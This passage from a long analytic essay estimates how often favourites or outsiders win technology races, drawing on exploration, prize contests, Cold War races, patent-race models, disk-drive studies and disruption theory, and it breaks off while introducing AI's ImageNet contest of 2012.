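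Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, found that the differences remained after he allowed for each expedition's goal, country and decade, and for its leader's experience. He blames the way governments organised expeditions. Governments often appointed leaders with little enthusiasm for the Arctic and had other people make the plans. Adolphus Greely of the US Army, for instance, followed orders to abandon his camp at a set time, and 19 of his men died before a rescue party arrived in 1884. Governments also adapted slowly. By 1875 explorers had been showing for decades how useful dog sledges and snowshoes were, but a British naval expedition under George Nares kept to military practice and failed badly.

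This is good evidence that money does not always make up for poor organisation, but weaker evidence about outsiders, because private explorers were often well-known people with rich friends. Robert Peary, for example, was a US Navy officer whose backers included some of New York's wealthiest men. Private money also did not guarantee sensible methods. Robert Scott raised much of the money for his last Antarctic expedition privately, and took ponies and motor sledges as well as dogs. He reached the South Pole in January 1912, 34 days after Roald Amundsen, who had relied on dogs and skis.

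It is sometimes disputed who won. *Who Discovered the Northwest Passage?* (Cavell, 2018) describes four rival claims. A parliamentary committee decided in 1855 that Robert McClure deserved the reward for discovering a passage, but later writers have preferred John Franklin, John Rae or Amundsen. McClure and Franklin led government expeditions and Amundsen led a private one, so whether the discovery counts as a government or a private success depends on whose claim is accepted.

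### Prizes for problems that company laboratories could not solve

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, its chief scientific adviser, insisted that the answer must come from astronomy. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) start from this story and ask whether people from outside a field generally do well in such contests.

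One study used records of 166 problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash for solutions to research problems. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. Anyone could enter, and the firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them. The average prize was about $30,000. Entrants solved 49 of the problems, or 30%.

A posted problem had a 30% chance of attracting a winning solution, but the average competitor's chance of winning was much lower. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten sent in a solution. Of the roughly 1,640 entries across all the problems, 75 won a prize, or less than 5%. Of the 14,659 people who had read at least one full description, 59 ever won, or about 1 in 250.

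Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had sent in entries and got complete answers from 320, including 39 winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step up the scale raised the probability of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. If that held across the whole scale, a complete outsider to the field would have a probability of winning about 20 points higher than a specialist's, a large difference given that only 12% of respondents had won.

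The estimate is shaky, however. Its standard error is 1.7 points, and it was no longer significant even at the 10% level when the researchers left out entries by teams. They also found that women, whom they treat as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were 23 points more likely to win than men. But only seven of the surveyed winners were women, and the raw gap among everyone who sent in a solution is far smaller, with 8% of women (9 of 113) and 6% of men (50 of 880) winning.

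The outsiders in this study were also well qualified. About two-thirds of those surveyed had a doctorate, and nearly three-quarters of the winners had built on an earlier solution, either their own or someone else's. Winners worked an average of 112 hours, compared with 33 for the rest. A physicist who solves a chemistry problem is somewhat like the Wrights in 1902, new to the field but well prepared.

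A bigger obstacle to using the result as a base rate is that the company's own chemists, the favourites, had usually tried and failed before InnoCentive's users saw the problem. The study therefore measures who does well after the specialists have failed, and can't show how often outsiders beat them when both start together. The companies may also have been looking for unusual answers after exhausting the usual ones.

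### How far behind the loser finished

Contests between states have fewer competitors and are better documented. The United States and the Soviet Union raced each other to several weapons and space achievements after the Second World War, and the time gaps between them are easy to calculate.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
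| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Full-range test of an intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

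Some of these gaps depend on how the achievement is defined. Counting the partly thermonuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 would cut the second gap to nine months. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

The United States and the Soviet Union each came first three times. In 1953, someone who knew only that the United States had won both bomb races would probably have picked it to win the next three races, and would have been wrong each time. But one of these two countries always won, and the loser usually caught up within a few years, helped by spies and by knowing that it could be done. So the favourite in this kind of contest can lose quite often without an outsider ever winning.

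### A small tally

Ten goals often come up in discussions of technology races: the Orteig Prize for flying from New York to Paris, the laser, the first satellite, the Moon landing, the atomic bomb, the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, the human genome, the US government's driverless vehicle contests, the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, and the COVID-19 vaccines. Under the earlier rules, a contest counts only if a document written before the result ranks the competitors, but most accounts of these races were written afterwards.

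The atomic bomb fails this test. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes teams in many countries that knew what the weapon might mean and tried to build it. But in March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the country might be in a race and that he had no idea how far the enemy had got. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme that same year, so for most of the race the Americans' rival had already dropped out.

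Sputnik does not count as an upset either, though people remember it as a humiliating one. In March 1957 American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. They did not rank the two countries or treat an American victory as certain, so they had less reason than the public to be shocked.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that few researchers in the race to build the laser expected the winning design to work. But he was writing more than sixty years later, and doubts about a design don't show how researchers ranked the people who might build one. The genome project had two prominent competitors, who disagreed about what would count as finishing. Newspapers followed the Orteig Prize and the X Prize closely, so their archives probably contain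 usable rankings of the competitors for both, and perhaps for the Kremer Prize.

That leaves three goals and five contests, because DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its vehicle challenge three times. The winning vaccine here is the first that a national regulator authorised on the results of a large trial. This excludes Sputnik V, which Russia approved in August 2020, before such a trial. The tally illustrates the method but is far too small to give a base rate.

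| Contest | Favourite, with source | Winner | Resources | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the Moon | United States (Wernher von Braun, April 1961) | United States, July 1969 | About $25 billion; some 400,000 workers at the peak | The Soviet Union never landed anyone |
| DARPA desert race, 2004 | Carnegie Mellon University (DARPA's starting order) | Nobody | University and private teams with sponsors | The best vehicle covered 7.4 of 142 miles |
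| DARPA desert race, 2005 | Carnegie Mellon (starting order) | Stanford University, second in that order | As above | 11 minutes |
| DARPA city race, 2007 | Carnegie Mellon (starting order) | Carnegie Mellon | As above, with some grants from DARPA | 19 minutes |
| COVID-19 vaccine | AstraZeneca and Oxford University (the World Health Organization's chief scientist, June 2020) | Pfizer and BioNTech, December 2020 | Billions of dollars in company money and government orders | 28 days ahead of the favourite |

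The favourite won two of the five contests and lost two to a strong rival, and in the fifth everyone failed. No outsider won. With so few contests, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 12% to 77% for the favourite's success rate and from zero to 43% for outsiders.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because three of the five contests were vehicle races with the same favourite, Carnegie Mellon. The favourites were also named at very different times. Von Braun gave his opinion eight years before the landing, whereas DARPA set its starting order from qualifying runs held just before each race, when picking the winner should have been much easier. Von Braun was also not neutral, because he ran the team that would build the rocket. He gave his opinion seventeen days after Gagarin's flight, when another observer could reasonably have named the Soviet Union, and the Moon landing would then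 count as a defeat for the favourite.

The rule about sources also biases the tally. Governments and large organisations record who is ahead, and archives keep the documents, but nobody writes intelligence estimates about contests such as human-powered flight. Requiring such records excludes many small contests that outsiders could have won, so the tally's count of zero outsider wins is probably too low.

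The vaccine result is hard to classify as a win for a large or a small company, although the favourite appears to have clearly lost. Pfizer was one of the largest drug companies in the world. BioNTech, the German company that designed the vaccine, had no product on the market. It could not have run a trial of more than 40,000 people or supplied several continents by itself. A forecaster who asked in January 2020 whether an obscure company would beat the giants would have needed to include a third outcome, in which the obscure company worked with one of them.

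### The desert race of 2005

No vehicle finished the 2004 race across the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Sandstorm, went furthest before it ran off a bend and got stuck. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held a second race over 132 miles in October 2005. Vehicles had to drive the course with nobody aboard and no remote control.

Carnegie Mellon returned with two vehicles, many sponsors and a year more experience than Stanford, which had formed its team after the first race. In the qualifying runs, Carnegie Mellon's newer vehicle, H1ghlander, came first, Stanford's Stanley came second and Carnegie Mellon's older vehicle, Sandstorm, came third, ahead of 20 other finalists. Stanford was new to the contest, but its team leader, Sebastian Thrun, had worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon until 2003.

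The teams received the route only two hours before the start. Carnegie Mellon had people use that time to study it on maps and set a speed for each stretch, and gave H1ghlander a fast plan and Sandstorm a cautious one. Stanford relied more on its car's sensors and software during the race. Stanley's roof-mounted lasers could assess the ground little more than 20 metres ahead, which was too short a range for high speed. Its software therefore learned what the ground that the lasers had found safe looked like on camera, and then searched for similar ground further ahead, which allowed the car to drive faster.

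H1ghlander led for about 100 miles. Then Stanley overtook it, because H1ghlander's engine kept losing power on the hills. Stanley finished in 6 hours 54 minutes, Sandstorm in 7 hours 5 and H1ghlander in 7 hours 14. Nobody could explain the engine trouble until 2017, when former team members discovered that pressing on a small electronic filter made the engine die.

Stanford's software was very good and might have won anyway. But three vehicles were only 20 minutes apart after seven hours, so one faulty part was probably enough to change the result. Carnegie Mellon had entered a second vehicle in case the first broke down, but still lost because it had told the second to drive carefully.

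### The race to the Moon

In April 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in space by almost any measure. President Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson to find a contest that the United States could win, and Johnson consulted von Braun, who led rocket development at NASA. Von Braun replied on 29 April that the Americans did not have a good chance of putting the first crewed laboratory in orbit. He thought they had a sporting chance of being first to send people round the Moon, and an excellent chance of being first to land them on it.

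He reasoned that a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet Union's existing ones. Neither country had such a rocket, so the Soviet lead would count for much less, and the Americans could use their larger economy to build one. Kennedy then chose the goal that suited his side. A rich competitor can sometimes decide what the race is about, so a count that includes the races it chose will make it look like a better bet.

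NASA received up to about 4% of the federal budget in its peak years. The Soviet government didn't commit to a Moon landing until 1964, and its designers quarrelled over which fuels and engines to use. Sergei Korolev, the best known of them, died in 1966. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage. The engineers lacked the facilities to fire that stage as a whole on the ground, so they had to find its faults in flight. The first N1 failed in February 1969, and the second fell back and destroyed its launch pad on 3 July, 17 days before two Americans landed on the Moon.

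In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months while it redesigned the capsule. NASA still won the race to the Moon because its lead over the Soviet Union was large enough to absorb the delay and it had the money to keep developing the rocket, lander and capsule at the same time.

Carnegie Mellon also had more resources of most kinds than its rival, but they could improve its finishing time by only minutes. Any of several teams could afford a car, some lasers and a year of programming, and all of them had seen what went wrong in 2004. The resources needed for the Moon race kept out all but one rival, which could not afford to test its rocket properly.

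### What a small team could afford

The goals left out of the tally because they had no prediction can still be used to compare resources, which are easier to establish afterwards than predictions.

| Goal | Winner | Main rivals | Next success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Paris without a stop, 1927 | Charles Lindbergh, with about $15,000 | Richard Byrd, with several times as much, and others | Another crew flew from New York to Germany two weeks later |
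| Laser, 1960 | Theodore Maiman, with about $50,000 from his employer, Hughes | The company TRG, with nearly $1 million from the Pentagon; Bell Laboratories | A different kind of laser followed about six months later |
| Human-powered flight round a figure of eight, 1977 | Paul MacCready and a group of friends and volunteers | University and aircraft-industry groups in Britain and Japan | No rival had completed the course |
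| Private spaceflight twice in two weeks, 2004 | Scaled Composites, with over $20 million from Paul Allen of Microsoft | About 25 other teams, mostly with much less | No other entrant reached space |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States, with about 130,000 workers at the peak | Germany, until 1942 | Soviet Union, 49 months later |
| First satellite, 1957 | Soviet Union, using its missile programme | United States | United States, 4 months later |
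| Draft of the human genome, 2000 | A draw | A public consortium and the company Celera | Joint announcement |

Modestly funded competitors won three of the four contests whose goals a small team could afford, and the richest competitor won the fourth. In the three contests that a small team could not afford, as in the Moon race, only a state programme or a large, well-funded organisation succeeded. These cases were selected for their fame, so the proportions mean little, but the way the small teams won is informative.

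Korzekwa observes that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use, because making something work at all is easier than making it work well. He thinks this helps to explain why Maiman built the first laser. Maiman's competitors were pursuing designs with clearer practical value, which were much harder to get right. Korzekwa says he has not tested his patterns rigorously, and he puts the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at about 50%.

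The small winners here fit the pattern well. Byrd wanted to show that ocean flying could become a regular service, and prepared a three-engined aeroplane with a crew of four. Lindbergh used one engine, flew alone and left his radio behind to save weight. Maiman chose a ruby crystal, which others had rejected because a published measurement suggested it wasted nearly all the light it absorbed. He repeated the measurement, found that ruby wasted only about a quarter, and built a laser small enough to hold in one hand. The Wrights had made a similar discovery when they stopped relying on other people's tables of lift.

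MacCready's advantage was that he could crash, repair his aircraft and try again quickly. His rivals tended to build refined machines that took a long time to mend. He built a huge, slow wing from aluminium tubes, piano wire and plastic film, which could crash at walking pace and often fly again the next day. It was useless for anything except winning the prize, but the rules did not require a practical aircraft.

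The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception to his pattern. A crude test device would probably have been easier to build, but the Americans wanted a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and from extremely scarce materials, so they had to solve many practical problems before their first test. No group of friends could have produced the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, however clever their design.

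A goal can also become cheaper during the race. When the public genome project began in 1990, its planners expected to need 15 years and $3 billion. In 1998 Craig Venter founded Celera to sequence the genome in three years for perhaps a tenth of the cost. He had faster machines and a different method, and he could use the data that the public project released every day. Two years later the two sides agreed to announce their drafts together at the White House.

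## What lets a leader keep its lead

To adjust a base rate to a particular race, a forecaster needs some idea of why leaders win or lose. Economists have studied this with models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make an invention gets the sole right to use it. Management researchers have mostly studied what happened to real companies when their industry's technology changed.

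### Why an incumbent might try less hard, or harder

An incumbent with a profitable product has a reason not to hurry, because a better product would take sales from the old one. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains that a firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn by innovating minus the profit it would earn otherwise. A monopolist already earns a lot without the invention, so it may gain less from it than a newcomer would.

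Richard Gilbert had earlier helped identify an opposing motive, the incumbent's wish to protect its monopoly. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), he and David Newbery pointed out that two competing sellers usually earn less between them than one monopolist. An entrant's arrival therefore costs the incumbent more than the entrant gains, so the incumbent should be willing to pay more for the patent than the entrant would.

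An example with invented figures shows both motives. An incumbent's product will earn $80 million over its remaining life if nobody improves on it, and $100 million if the incumbent patents a modest improvement. If an entrant patents the improvement instead, the two firms compete, with the entrant earning $50 million and the incumbent $30 million.

The patent is worth $50 million to the entrant. Its worth to the incumbent depends on what would happen otherwise. If the entrant would certainly get it, the incumbent earns 100 instead of 30, a gain of 70. If nobody else would ever make the invention, the incumbent earns 100 instead of 80, a gain of only 20. With q as the chance that the entrant would succeed if the incumbent did not, the incumbent's gain is

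100 − 30q − 80(1 − q) = 20 + 50q

which exceeds the entrant's 50 once q is above 60%.

Suppose a radical invention would make the old product worthless and earn $400 million for whichever firm patented it. The entrant would gain the full $400 million. The incumbent would gain 400 − 80(1 − q), where 80 is its profit from the old product in millions of dollars and q is the entrant's chance of success. The incumbent therefore gains less than the entrant unless the entrant is certain to succeed.

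| Invention | Entrant's gain | Incumbent's gain if the entrant would certainly succeed | Incumbent's gain if the entrant had a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement | $50 million | $70 million | $30 million |
| Radical invention | $400 million | $400 million | $336 million |

Gilbert and Newbery treated the race as an auction in which the highest bidder is sure to get the patent, so an incumbent that lets an entrant outbid it knows it will lose its monopoly. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum 1983) dropped that certainty. In its model, research gives a firm only a chance of success at any moment, and the incumbent keeps its current profits until somebody succeeds. If the incumbent spends a little less on research, it lowers its chance of winning but makes those profits last longer. When the invention is radical enough, the incumbent spends less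 than a single entrant and is less likely to win. Against several equal entrants, it is less likely to win than any one of them.

Reinganum thought the assumption about certainty explained the disagreement. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, considers this overstated, because the models also differ in who moves first. Gilbert and Newbery's auction in effect lets the incumbent commit its money before the entrant, while Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery later built an example with simultaneous choices and no uncertainty about the research, and the entrant was still more likely to win. Vickers concludes that uncertainty and the order of moves both matter.

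Either way, the replacement effect can be quite small. In Reinganum's model, if the invention is the radical one from the example, the interest rate is 10% and research costs give each firm roughly a one-in-six chance of success per year, the incumbent wins 49% of the time against one entrant. Even if research is so hard that neither firm can expect to succeed for a long time, the figure only falls to about 44%. Both figures assume that the firms are equally good at research, and a moderate difference in skill could easily matter more than the replacement effect. An incumbent's reluctance to replace its own product is therefore a reason to lower its estimated chances only slightly, unless there is evidence that it has stopped trying.

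The motive to keep rivals out also has limits. Vickers shows that an incumbent has to win every patent that would let a rival in, while the entrant needs only one. If either of two patents would let the entrant in on the terms of the modest improvement, the incumbent would have to bid 50 for each, or 100 in all, to protect a gain of 70, so it would do better to let the entrant in.

Salant (1982), in a comment on Gilbert and Newbery's paper, raised another objection, which is that patents can change hands. If the winner can freely sell the patent to the other firm, whoever is better at research should win, since both firms can share in the monopoly afterwards. Vickers replies that competition law would usually block such a sale, and that an incumbent's experience often makes it at least as good at research as its rivals. (He gives oil companies and nuclear energy as a case where it would not.)

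### How far ahead is far enough

In these models each firm decides once how hard to try. Real competitors watch each other and adjust, and a firm that has fallen behind may give up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with an extreme case. Two firms have the same costs, and each firm's chance of a discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to support one research programme but not two. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it will always have more experience and will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a competitor. The later firm would then have to quit, and because it can foresee this, it never starts. A head start of any length is enough, even though the later firm might have made the discovery first by luck.

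The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it could. In one, research passes through stages, such as a preliminary discovery followed by a working design. A follower that is lucky in the first stage takes the lead, and the former leader may be the one to quit.

The other is for progress to be hidden. In their third model, firms learn of a rival's work only after a delay, and can advance one step at a time cheaply or two steps at a higher cost. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues one step at a time. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes pays for the double step, hoping to draw level before the leader notices. The leader can't tell which, so it sometimes pays for the double step too. As the delay gets shorter, the follower's chance to catch up unnoticed disappears.

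Secrecy does not always protect the leader, because it can hide a follower who is catching up. But it can also help a leader extend its lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI companies that could agree to slow down. In the model, a longer delay before new capabilities become visible lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Christopher Harris and Vickers worked out what "far enough ahead" means when two firms take turns and can see everything. It depends on each firm's distance from the goal, its efficiency, its patience and how much it values winning. A firm that is further from the goal can therefore still scare off its rival if it values the prize much more.

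Vickers then added luck. In his model, the first firm to complete a set number of stages wins, and a firm that tries harder is likely to finish its next stage sooner. He calculated the best level of effort for each position. When both firms have one stage left, they try very hard. When one firm has one stage left and the other has three, the leader tries about a quarter as hard as in the tied race, and the follower about a tenth as hard. These effort levels imply the following chances. The middle column gives the chances if both firms always tried equally hard.

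| Stages left | Leader's chance with equal effort | Leader's chance when both adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 2, follower 3 | 69% | 77% |
| Leader 1, follower 2 | 75% | 80% |
| Leader 1, follower 3 | 88% | 94% |

Most of the leader's advantage comes from having less left to do, and the follower's discouragement adds 5 to 9 percentage points. A follower one stage behind still wins about one race in five. The exact figures depend on the cost formula Vickers chose, but they suggest that a forecaster should count the separate problems that the leader has solved and the follower hasn't, rather than measure the gap only in months or money.

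Firms may also race repeatedly. In Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985), each winner enjoys a temporary monopoly until a better invention displaces it. Vickers finds that the pattern depends on how fiercely firms compete for customers. If they compete hard on price, the firm with lower costs has more to gain from the next invention, and it keeps winning. If competition is milder and the inventions are modest, the firm that is behind has more to gain, so the lead changes hands.

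### Disk-drive makers that trailed the leader

Each of these results follows from its own assumptions, so choosing between them requires evidence. Josh Lerner tested them in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), using makers of computer disk drives. These firms competed to store more data in the same space, so their progress is easy to measure and it is clear who was ahead at any time. He found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's work predicts.

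Lerner allowed for other explanations, including how much opportunity the technology offered, whether firms were short of money, and the turnover of firms in the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. He had reason to expect this, because in both situations a firm has less cause to respond to any one rival.

*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists two other studies, from 1995 and 2004, in which firms that were behind made more effort to catch up.

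But a follower can innovate more often than the leader without overtaking it. A firm with a poor drive can improve it by copying what the leader has already done, while the leader has to do something new. There are also more followers than leaders, so at least one of them will often improve its drive in a given year, even if no single follower is much more likely to do so than the leader. Lerner's result is good evidence that leaders should expect pressure from followers, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular follower will succeed.

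*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, a later study of the disk drive industry from 1977 to 1997, shows that leaders were most exposed when a generation of drives was still young. Small firms that pioneered a generation or improved a young one brought their inventions to market themselves. In mature generations, small firms tended to license their inventions to others, and the same leaders stayed in front.

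### Skills that carry over and skills that do not

A new generation of technology may hurt a leader by making its skills less valuable. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson developed this idea in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), a study of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries over several decades. They divided major technical advances into those that build on what existing firms know ("competence-enhancing") and those that make it useless ("competence-destroying"). In cement, the rotary kiln of the 1890s required different skills from the upright kilns it replaced, while the longer rotary kilns that followed built on those new skills. New firms tended to introduce the competence-destroying advances, and established firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing ones.

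This would fit the incumbents' better post-war record in Chandy and Tellis's count, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a new technology will make old skills useless. An observer who already knows that new firms won will be tempted to say that it did.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described a less obvious danger in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). A firm knows about the components of its product and about how they work together. The second kind of knowledge gets built into how the firm organises its teams and which problems its engineers look for. An innovation that changes how the components fit together but leaves the components much the same can therefore look trivial to the established firm.

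The evidence came from the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments led the market for machines that pressed the pattern mask directly against the wafer. The next generation left a tiny gap between mask and wafer, which changed how accurately several other parts had to work together. When Canon brought out a successful machine of this type, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They recognised the parts but missed the changes in how those parts worked together. The leading firm changed repeatedly as the industry moved from one generation to the next.

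Disk drives fit the same account. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, found in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) that entrants had an advantage in changes to the drive's architecture but not in new components. A leader may therefore be safer when the new technology is a difficult component, which it has the laboratories to develop, than when it is an easy rearrangement of old components.

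### Disruption

Christensen came to think that the leaders' main problem was their customers. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), he set out to explain why the leading manufacturers found it so hard to repeat their success when technology and markets changed. He turned the answer into a general theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

In the late 1970s the leading firms sold 14-inch disk drives to makers of mainframe computers, who wanted at least 300 megabytes. The first 8-inch drives held only 10 to 40 megabytes, too little for mainframes, so most of the leading firms did not pursue them. New firms sold them to makers of minicomputers, who cared more about physical size. The 8-inch drives improved faster than mainframe makers' needs grew, and within a few years they were good enough for mainframes too. By then the new firms had the experience in making them, and the old leaders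 lost their original market as well.

The pattern repeated with smaller disks. Seagate, which led in 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Its main customers, who made desktop computers, were not interested, and Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company, sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers.

Christensen called this process disruption. A disruptive product is worse by the standards of the leader's best customers, but it is cheaper, smaller or easier to use, so it first sells to people whom the leader does not much want to serve. The leader could make it but has a sensible commercial reason not to. When a new product is instead better for existing customers, which Christensen called a sustaining innovation, incumbents usually win. To tell the two cases apart before the result is known, a forecaster can check who is buying the outsider's product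 and whether the leader wants those buyers.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The Disruption Machine* (2014), an article in The New Yorker. She argued that Christensen had hand-picked his cases and judged success over periods that suited his argument. Seagate, one of her examples, had been slow to sell 3.5-inch drives, but it bought a competitor's drive business in 1989 and was the largest company in the industry in 1997, when Christensen's book came out. Many of the entrants that were supposed to have beaten the incumbents had disappeared.

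Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh made a more systematic check in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples in two books, and consulted 79 experts on the industries involved. They looked for four elements of the theory:

- incumbents were steadily improving their products;
- the improvements went beyond what customers needed;
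- incumbents had the ability to respond to the threat;
- incumbents failed because of the disruption.

Only 7 of the 77 cases, or 9%, had all four. In others, the incumbents had never been able to respond, their business had declined for reasons such as high pension costs, or it had not declined at all.

Requiring all four elements is a strict test, and a case that meets three may still support much of the theory. The experts also gave their opinions long after the events. But Christensen had picked these cases to illustrate his theory, so a random set of industries would probably fit it less well.

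Christensen told Bloomberg Businessweek that Lepore had ignored the later books in which he revised the theory. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), he and two colleagues complained that people now called any newcomer that shook up an industry disruptive. They added that disruption can take decades and that not every disruptive company succeeds. By their definition, Uber was not disruptive, because it offered existing taxi customers a better service. This clarifies the term but makes the theory harder to test, because an incumbent's survival is hardly evidence against it if disruption may take decades or fail.

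The observation about customers is useful in a forecast as one condition among several, but the general claim that good companies tend to fall this way has too little support to serve as a base rate.

### Whether the first firm stays first

The Wrights' early lead in aviation lasted only a few years, and the best-known study of markets, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), suggests that this is common. Earlier research had found that pioneers kept a large share of their markets, around 30% on average. But it relied on surveys in which surviving companies described themselves, so it left out pioneers that had failed, and successful latecomers could claim to have been pioneers.

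Golder and Tellis used publications from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed. Their average market share was 10%, and they led only 11% of the categories. Chux, for example, was the first disposable nappy sold in the United States, decades before Pampers.

With about ten brands per category, a brand picked at random would have led roughly 10% of the time, so being first seems to have given little advantage by itself. Firms that led the market during its early growth did well. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8% of them failed, though this overstates their advantage because a firm had to be successful already to count as an early leader. A company that is ahead in a large and growing market therefore has better prospects than the 11%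 figure implies.

Coming first can still help, for reasons that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) summarise from earlier research in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The first firm may be able to patent its invention or keep it secret, and its customers may find switching troublesome. It can also secure scarce supplies and skilled people before its rivals do. Late entrants, however, can use the first firm's research without paying for it, and they know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues accept that late entrants' advantages can outweigh those of being first, and cite other researchers who argue that they often do.

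How hard it is to copy the first firm determines which set of advantages is larger. The Wrights had a patent and tried secrecy, but anyone who had watched Wilbur fly at Le Mans could see what to aim for.

### A checklist for adjusting the base rate

The conditions below come from the models and studies in this section and from the races described earlier.

| Condition | Favours the leader | Favours an outsider |
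|---|---|---|
| Cost of a serious attempt | Few can pay, as with the Moon landing | Many can pay, as with human-powered flight |
| Cost of a failed trial | A failure takes months or years to repair | A competitor can try again within days |
| Access to knowledge | The leader's methods stay secret | Competitors publish, or staff take their knowledge elsewhere |
| Accumulated skill | The next step uses what the leader already does well | A change of method makes the leader's skill useless or misleading |
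| Size of the gap | The follower is two or more stages behind and knows it | The follower is one stage behind, or can advance unseen |
| Routes to the goal | There is one route, which the leader can buy or block | There are several routes, and the leader can't cover them all |
| First customers | The leader's own customers want the new product | The first buyers are people the leader does not want to serve |

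Nobody has measured how much weight each condition deserves, so the table can suggest which way to adjust a forecast, but not by how much. The rows also overlap. Expensive attempts usually have expensive failures, so a forecaster who adjusted fully for both would count the same fact twice. It is safer to fill in the table before thinking about particular companies, and to make a large adjustment only when most of the rows point in the same direction.

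The race to build a flying machine in 1902 met nearly every condition that favours an outsider. A glider was cheap, a crash in the sand did little damage, the earlier work was in print, and Langley's engine did not help him steer. In the Moon race, nearly all of these conditions were reversed. Neither race can test the checklist, because the checklist is partly based on both.

Several of the conditions in the right-hand column also help large competitors. A change of method can make the leader's skill useless while the next attempt remains so expensive that only other rich firms can afford it. In that case the forecaster should lower the favourite's chance and give most of the difference to its strongest rivals. An unknown outsider's chance rises much only if it can also afford a serious attempt.

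## Who has led in artificial intelligence since 2012

AI has had many smaller races with definite goals, although the question of who will win AI as a whole has no answer. Five of these races often come up in arguments about outsiders: the ImageNet contest of 2012, the protein-structure contest of 2018, ChatGPT's launch in 2022, Anthropic's rise to the front by 2024, and DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. They show what a successful newcomer in AI looks like. But people remember them because the results were surprising, so a count based on them would be biased towards upsets. An index covering the period since 2023 ranks most of the leading models, which allows a count that doesn't depend on memory.

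### Two graphics cards at ImageNet

In the ImageNet contest, software had to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses per picture. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed by hand, such as summaries of edges and textures. The 2011 winner, from Xerox's European research centre, got 25.8% of the pictures wrong.

Neural networks, which learn their own features from examples, were out of favour. According to *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022), researchers had sidelined them for methods with a firmer theory. Early in 2012, before the contest, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network that would win it, withdrew a paper from a leading computer-vision conference because he thought its reviewers were dismissing learned features out of hand. Nobody seems to have published a ranking of the teams beforehand, but an informed person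 would probably have backed one that used hand-designed features.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network now called AlexNet. It got 15.3% of the pictures wrong. The runner-up got 26.2% wrong, which was no better than the previous year's winner. Training AlexNet took six days on two gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each.

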